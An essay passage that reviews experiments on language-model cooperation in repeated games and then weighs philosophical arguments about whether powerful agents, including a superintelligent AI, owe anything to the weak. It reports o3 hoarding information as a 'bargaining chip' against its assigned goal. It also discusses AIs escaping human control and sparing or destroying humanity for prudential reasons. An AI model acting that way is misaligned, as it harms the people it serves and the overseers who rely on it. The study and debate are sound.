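*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The sample prompt describes the rules and payoffs but doesn't tell the model what to aim for. The models were about equally good at games that reward coordination or thinking several steps ahead, but they differed widely in ten games of cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In these ten games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time. For comparison, humans cooperate in about 37 per cent of single-round prisoner's dilemmas.

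The experiment's design explains part of this gap. Claude Opus 4.6 and eight other leading models played each game only once against each of a set of fixed strategies, such as Tit for Tat. The other 16 models, including GPT-5 Nano, also played against one another, and so met many partners that defected. But this can't explain most of the difference, because in rounds where the other player had just cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2 per cent.

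Most of the games had a known length of ten rounds, so a selfish player would defect in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 per cent of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 per cent of tenth rounds, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for humans. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may not have reasoned backwards from the last round. A habit of cooperating instilled by training would also produce these results.

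These results seem to conflict with those of Tewolde and colleagues, whose modern models nearly always defected in single rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was tested in both studies, cooperated in 32 per cent of Affonso's final rounds, where the incentives are the same as in a single round. One likely reason is that Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximise its own points. Another is that its partner might have cooperated in all nine earlier rounds of Affonso's game, and Claude may have been reciprocating.

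A prompt with a selfish goal tests whether a model can work out what serves that goal, which is what the argument for a universal morality depends on. A prompt without a goal shows what the model's training has inclined it to do. This is important for predicting how real AI systems will behave, but it doesn't show whether an agent with other goals would have any reason to cooperate.

### Does better reasoning bring cooperation?

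Affonso's games count against any simple rule that more capable models cooperate more, or that they cooperate less. Cooperation rose from 8 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for the newer and more capable Gemini 3 Flash. But among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6 per cent for its successor, GPT-5 Mini. All of these models faced the same mix of opponents, so the comparison is fairly good.

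A more capable model can fail to cooperate even when it loses nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested ten copies of the same model working together for 20 rounds. Each copy had two tasks at a time, and each task needed four pieces of information, which other copies often held. A copy could send a piece without penalty and still keep it. The researchers told every copy to maximise the whole group's revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting the pieces it needed, sending those that others requested and submitting finished work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161 and OpenAI's o3-mini 103. The more capable o3 completed only 34.

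The researchers then automated half of the exchange. When software answered every request on o3's behalf, o3 reached 95 per cent of the simple program's total, so it could do the work. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15 per cent. In its private notes, o3 treated information as something to bargain with, writing in one that "Q50 (value 100) will be a great bargaining chip." A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of a task's value, nearly tripled the number of tasks o3 completed.

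This explanation fits o3 better than o3-mini. When copies of o3-mini made their own requests, they answered 95 per cent of them, but when software made the requests, o3-mini reached only 17 per cent of the program's total. A model unwilling to share would have refused in both cases. Perhaps the many automatic requests confused it.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability doesn't predict cooperation, since they found almost no correlation between the two (0.16). But with only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The results do show that a better reasoner can cooperate less, and that having a reason to cooperate isn't enough to make a model do it. o3 still haggled when sharing was the best way to achieve the goal it had been given. So all agents could have reason to follow a norm without all of them following it, even if they are good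 at reasoning.

Kundu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory. Waser and Hall might welcome this trend. If it continues, future models may cooperate more readily with their near copies, though it gives them no new reason to cooperate with anyone else.

### Long memories

Agents who meet repeatedly can keep each other honest only if they remember some of what happened. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested whether remembering more is better. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had copies of each play four kinds of dilemma for up to 500 rounds. They told the models to seek long-term reward and informed them that after each round there was a 99 per cent chance of another. These conditions are nearly ideal for cooperation. The researchers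 varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80.

With no memory, most of the models hardly cooperated in the public goods and trust games. Cooperation usually rose sharply when they could see the last two rounds. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the models saw more past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas when it could see two rounds, and in 21 per cent when it could see 80. In the other ten combinations, the models cooperated at least 95 per cent of the time however many rounds they could see.

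The decline in cooperation seems to come from what the record contains rather than its length. In the trust game, the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented ones in which everybody had cooperated, and cooperation largely recovered. In a real record, a defection stays visible for 80 rounds and gives the players a reason to retaliate, much as a single mistake can start a cycle of retaliation between two Tit for Tat players. When players see only the last two rounds, the defection soon drops out of view.

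This doesn't mean that cooperation was against the models' interests. Gemma-3-12B's reward in the trust game fell from 8.59 with two visible rounds to 5.19 with 80, so by holding grudges it did worse at the goal the researchers had set. Other models avoided the trap, and these seven are much less capable than the best models of 2026, so the problem may not last. (Tewolde and colleagues found that memory made little difference in repeated games, but they only compared records of two, three and four rounds.)

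Written reasoning often made the decline worse. In the game where it did worst, with 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it gave only its move, but cooperated 7 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. Kundu and colleagues, however, found that more reasoning brought models' choices closer to what their theory of similarity predicts. These findings are compatible if reasoning makes a model respond more strongly to whatever information favours a move, such as a list of old betrayals that favours retaliating or a high similarity score that favours cooperating.

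A further experiment gives some support to Hall's view that foresight leads to cooperation. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation in that game rose from 50 per cent to nearly 100. In the trust game, which it wasn't trained on, cooperation rose from 35 per cent to 100. But 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead.

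### From language models to rational agents

These models learned from human writing, including a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma. A model may defect at once because it is repeating a textbook, or cooperate with its copy because it is repeating Hofstadter. The models in the CoopEval study did best at the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this is partly because it is so common in the training data. Many models could likewise agree on a rule because they were trained on the same texts. An alien intelligence arriving at the same rule would be much stronger evidence that reason leads to it.

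Developers also train their models to behave in particular ways. Affonso found that a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or generation. The four leading Claude models cooperated between 69 and 72 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's eight models ranged from 1.5 to 54 per cent. This suggests that training can change how cooperative a model is without changing its skill much, as we would expect from the orthogonality thesis. But it isn't direct evidence for that thesis, because a model's moves in a game don't reveal its final goals. A model that maximises points on request may not care about points at all, whereas the paperclip machine would have real paperclips at stake. The model's written reasons may also be rationalisations.

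Given those limits, the experiments best support premise 4 of the universalist argument, that cooperation lasts only where agents follow certain norms and lose by breaking them. In CoopEval, the same models with the same selfish instructions went from almost no cooperation to a good deal of it when the rules changed so that cheating lowered their payoffs. The experiments provide much less evidence about premise 3, that agents get more in the long run by cooperating than by fighting. The researchers chose payoffs that made mutual cooperation better than mutual defection, so they assumed much of what the premise claims.

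The results suggest that intelligence alone may not lead agents to the same norms. Models with similar skills treated their partners very differently, and some strong reasoners failed to cooperate even when cooperating was clearly the best way to reach their assigned goal.

The games did not test premise 2, that every agent lives among others who can help or hinder it, because their rules made it true. No player could permanently disable another, take what it produced or become strong enough to do without it. A model that cooperated in every round might still behave differently towards people who had nothing to offer it and no way to retaliate.

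## What mutual advantage owes to the weak, and whether it is morality

Hume considers people with nothing to offer and no way to retaliate in the same book that contains the sensible knave. In *Of Justice*, he imagines creatures living among us that can reason but are so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice. They would own nothing, because they would have to hand over whatever we wanted and would keep the rest only with our permission.

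This follows from Hume's view that justice exists because it is useful. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would need rules of property, and after a shipwreck people may grab whatever will save them. He thinks such rules would be just as useless between us and the weak creatures, since we could break the rules without suffering. But the creatures would find the rules extremely useful, so "useless" can only mean useless to the strong. *Hume on Resentment* points out that the creatures have enough reason to obey orders, give up their possessions and resent their position, so they lack only power.

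Hume says that animals are plainly in this situation. He adds that Europeans, because of their superiority to the "Indians", imagined that they stood in the same relation to them as to animals, and threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". In his own example, then, humanity failed to protect people once justice no longer did. He also mentions nations where men allow women no property. Men are strong enough to maintain this when they act together, but he thinks women can usually overcome it through charm.

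### Who is left out

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a party counts in a bargain only if it can add to what the others produce, or at least threaten to disrupt it. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable*, calls people vulnerable if they contribute less than they need to survive, and notes that someone who can't threaten anybody is vulnerable in a second way. An ox contributes a great deal, but the farmer only has to feed it in return. Infants can neither contribute nor threaten. Most will eventually be able to, but some severely disabled people never will. Future generations may become far stronger than we are and still be unable to do anything to us. Parents can come to an understanding with their children, but nobody alive today will get anything back from a person born in 2300.

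Humans could join this list if machines became much more powerful than humans. *Against Coercion* proposes a contract between humans and AIs for mutual benefit, partly because humans can't keep control forever over faster and more intelligent systems. That is a good reason not to rely on control, but the contract would be another promise from a rising power, and humans couldn't count on that promise once they lost their leverage.

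Philosophers call this problem the Vulnerability Objection. As Eriksson describes it, many people think that if justice requires anything, it requires that nobody starve because they are ill or disabled. A theory that gives such people no claim to a share may be a good theory of bargaining, but it doesn't look like a theory of justice.

### The strong may care about the weak

Hume answers that justice is only one part of morality and that humanity covers the rest. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, concludes that humanity doesn't protect the vulnerable well enough. In Hume's account, we can feel for strangers, animals and even characters in plays, but we mostly act for people close to us. He admits that we are "naturally very limited in our kindness and affection". He thinks that parents have a duty to care for their children and that the rich ought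 to share with the poor. But he considers someone who does nothing for people outside their own circle less admirable than someone who does, not vicious.

Relying on other people's affection also misidentifies who is wronged. If parents' love is all that protects a child, then a stranger who injures the child has wronged only the parents, and an orphan whom nobody loves has no protection.

This reply is even less useful to someone looking for a universal morality. The paperclip machine has no feeling of humanity, so if the weak depend on that feeling for protection, no norm that binds every rational agent protects them.

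### Anyone may become weak

Healthy people fall ill and grow old, so they have a selfish reason to support rules that help people who cannot look after themselves. Vanderschraaf's *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011) defends mutual advantage against the objection that it excludes people who cannot contribute. His book *Strategic Justice* (2019) contains a game meant to show that self-interested people could share even with those who never contribute.

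In each round of the game Eriksson describes, people are randomly paired and assigned roles. A provider produces something and decides how much to offer the other person. An active recipient can refuse a bad offer and destroy the goods, which gives the provider a reason to offer more. An inactive recipient cannot retaliate. Because people play the inactive role often enough, they do better if providers always offer half than if providers share only with those who can retaliate. A provider who offers an innocent person less than half becomes "guilty". From then on, nobody offers the guilty person anything, and active recipients refuse whatever the guilty person offers, however generous.

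Whether sharing with the helpless benefits me depends on how likely I am to become helpless. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a whole harvest is worth 10 to whoever eats it and half a harvest is worth 7, because the first meals matter most. When a farmer meets someone too ill to work, the farmer can keep everything, getting 10 and leaving the other with 0, or share, so that each gets 7. If *q* is my chance of being the ill person, I average 10(1 − *q*) when farmers keep everything and 7 when they share, so sharing is better for me if *q* is greater than 0.3. Sharing would be worse for a machine that keeps backups of itself and expects almost never to be helpless.

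Eriksson's main objection is that we can often tell who will never be able to contribute. Healthy people could then share with each other during illness and leave out anyone who won't recover. They would have all the insurance they need, and each farmer would save 3 at every meeting with a permanently helpless person. Vanderschraaf avoids this result by requiring contributions only from people who are able to make them. Eriksson replies that a theory with this rule is no longer a theory of mutual advantage.

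The punishments could still protect the permanently helpless. If everyone treats a farmer who neglects them as guilty, each farmer does best by sharing. But a custom of punishing only those who neglect future contributors would be just as stable, and every contributor would be better off under it. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the claim that such theories can't protect the vulnerable from the claim that they can't guarantee their protection. Vanderschraaf's game is an answer to the first claim but not the second. It also doesn't protect animals or future generations, since no farmer expects to become a member of either group.

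### Can exclusion last?

Another reply is that people couldn't live with rules that excluded their own children and ageing parents. Most of us care about them as much as about anything, so we would break or overthrow such rules. This improves on Hume's answer because it gives everyone a reason to want a firm rule, instead of leaving each case to somebody's kindness.

History suggests that people can tolerate a good deal of exclusion. For centuries, Roman law let fathers abandon newborn babies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carole Pateman and Charles Mills read the social contract as a real historical agreement to maintain male dominance and white supremacy. If they are right, agreements among the strong have lasted a very long time while excluding most people.

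Many of these arrangements eventually broke down, but the people they excluded, like the slaves Goertzel discussed, were never weak in Hume's sense. Cattle and infants can't organise a revolt, so their exclusion is stable unless someone stronger takes their side.

### A stronger agent may be watching

An agent that has defeated everyone it knows of can't be sure that nobody stronger exists. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, uses this uncertainty to argue that benevolence is a convergent instrumental goal. The message is written to future AIs, in the hope that one will read it early in its development. Such an AI might be in a simulation run to test how it treats its makers. Looking after humanity might take a millionth of its resources, which would be worthwhile if it raised the AI's chance of survival by more than a millionth. Humans would do very well from this, since a millionth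 of a galaxy is about 100,000 stars.

Turchin builds on Rolf Nelson's 2007 promise that if humans built a friendly AI, it would simulate the hostile AIs that others might have built, and switch off any that destroyed humanity in the simulation. A real hostile AI would then have to consider whether it was one of the copies.

We can work out roughly how likely such a judge has to be. Let *f* be the share of its resources that an AI gives up by sparing humans, and *L* the share it would lose as a punishment. Let *p* be the probability that a stronger agent will punish it for destroying humans, and *q* the probability that one will punish it for sparing them. Sparing them pays if

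(*p* − *q*)*L* > *f*

If the punishment is losing everything, *L* is 1, and with Turchin's figure for *f*, *p* has to exceed *q* by more than one in a million. That gap seems small, but *f* is much larger for a young AI that controls little and still has enemies. If leaving humans free gave them a 1 per cent chance of stopping it, *f* would be about 0.01, and the gap between *p* and *q* would have to be ten thousand times as large.

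The argument resembles Pascal's wager, in which the possible reward is so great that one should believe in God. The usual objection to Pascal is that some other god might punish believers, and *q* is the corresponding possibility here. Turchin replies that the two sides aren't symmetrical, because an AI that spares humans can still kill them later, while one that kills them can't bring them back. This is a good reason to wait but not to spare humans permanently, and an AI could also keep its options open by storing enough information to recreate people. In one part of his message, Turchin even asks the AI to kill us reversibly if it must kill us.

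### What would the stronger agent want?

Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that very powerful agents probably exist somewhere. The universe may be infinite and so contain infinitely many advanced civilisations, we may live in a simulation, or there may be a god. He calls whoever dominates at the largest scale the "cosmic host" and suggests that its members may share norms. We would have a prudential reason to follow these norms if the host could affect us. We might also have a moral reason, much as a guest should respect the rules of the house even when they seem odd.

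*What can we say about the cosmic host* lists five assumptions behind this idea: that we can usefully think of such beings as rational, that some of them can coordinate, that they have stable preferences about the cosmos at large, that these preferences give us reasons to act, and that a superintelligence could discover them. Even if each assumption had only an even chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be about a 3 per cent chance that all five were true. That is far more than one in a million, so doubts about whether the host exists don't defeat the wager.

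The bigger problem is that none of the five assumptions implies that the host protects the weak. Bostrom mentions that the host's norms might give more votes to more powerful civilisations, or one vote per joule of energy. He also considers a host made up mostly of AIs that didn't turn out as their makers intended. If such AIs tend to share a goal, they might want the next AI to go wrong in the same way. Turchin concedes that a similar argument could backfire if an AI concluded that a hostile AI dominates the universe.

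Alexander (2018), in *The Hour I First Believed*, tries to show that the norm would be a good one. He published the essay on April Fools' Day and offers it as speculation. It starts with agents that can't communicate but can simulate each other, so each can work out what deal the other would accept. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war against one that wants thumbtacks. Instead of fighting, they could merge into a single AI that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander suggests that superintelligences in different universes could predict each other well enough to do the same, until all of them served a single combined set of values.

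A 60–40 split still favours the strong. To correct this, Alexander borrows a puzzle in which God tosses a coin. If it lands heads, God asks you for $5. If it lands tails, God gives you $1 million, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being the kind of person who pays is worth almost $500,000 on average, even though paying after heads just costs you $5. Alexander thinks strong agents might similarly give extra weight to the weak, because they could have been weak themselves. The pact would then maximise the total utility of everyone willing to join, which is what utilitarians think morality requires. The combined superintelligence might also reward good people after they die, by continuing their lives in a simulation.

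This argument extends the claim that anyone may become weak to agents that know they never will. Alexander assumes that every mathematically coherent universe exists, so a weak counterpart of the strong agent may exist in one of them. But the argument works only if the paperclip machine also cares about paperclips in universes it can never reach, and reasons in a way that makes it pay after the coin lands heads. The pact also covers only those willing to join it. Cattle can't join, so they would depend on members that happened to care about them, and other members might want them to suffer.

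There is some reason to think *p* is greater than *q*. Species with altruistic values will have built some of the strong agents, and agents that are never sure they are the strongest have a reason to support a rule that protects the weaker party. A cautious AI might therefore keep humans alive if doing so took few resources. But humans would get only what a possible judge is likely to demand. Bostrom also notes that some prudential reasons for following cosmic norms may depend on uncertainty, so an AI that learned more about the universe could lose them.

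### The wrong kind of reason

Suppose the argument works, and the paperclip machine spares humanity because someone may be watching. Most of us would call this prudent, but we might hesitate to call it moral. Prichard (1912), in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?*, makes a similar complaint about philosophers from Plato to Mill, who he says tried to justify morality by showing that it makes us happy. When we ask why we should keep our promises even when it leaves us worse off, we want to know whether we really ought to. Prichard says that proving it benefits us "only makes us want to keep them". According to Hurka (2014), in *Underivative Duty*, other philosophers of the period shared Prichard's most important views, but Prichard often defended them best.

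The complaint is most convincing when nobody can find out what we have done. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon describes a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to kill the king and take his throne. Because nobody can see him, the shepherd doesn't need to fear punishment or a bad reputation. A watcher who could see him despite the ring would give him a reason to behave, but murdering the king seems wrong whether or not anyone can see him.

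Contractarians can reply that people need not follow a norm for the reason that makes it binding. Traffic lights exist to prevent crashes, but a driver can stop at one simply because it is red. Prichard himself separates rightness from motive. He says that if I pay my bills only because I fear the county court, I have still done what I ought, though not in the way I ought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Anita Superson's point that Gauthier doesn't answer the sceptic who thinks it is enough to act morally without being moved by morality. Gauthier could accept this, since he was trying to show that we have reason to act morally.

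Self-interest can lead an agent to acquire a motive that isn't self-interested, which is a good answer to the complaint about motives. Bostrom's AI, for example, adopts promise-keeping as a final goal, so it would keep its promises even when nobody would know if it broke them.

But it doesn't change whom the norms protect. For Prichard, I ought to pay my bills because I promised to, and that remains true if the court closes down. If advantage is what makes a norm binding, the norm stops binding when the advantage disappears. An agent choosing its motives for the sake of trade would want to be loyal to its trading partners. It would have no reason to care about creatures that can't trade, unless its partners took kindness to the weak as a sign of reliability. People look for this sign when they distrust someone who is charming to the boss and rude to the waiter. But machines that could read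 each other's code wouldn't need it, because they could see that an agent always keeps its word to its equals and trade with it even if it ignores everyone else.

Prichard's own view easily covers many of the weak. He thinks the duty not to hurt other people's feelings depends only on our all being human and living in the same world, not on whether they are useful or dangerous to us. He holds that once we fully understand the situation, we see such duties directly, as we see that a three-sided figure must have three angles. He doesn't say here what a machine would owe us. The paperclip machine can also see that a three-sided figure must have three angles, because mistakes about shapes would leave it with fewer paperclips. But if it fails to see that it ought not to hurt anyone, Prichard has no further argument to offer it, and he thinks asking for one is a mistake.
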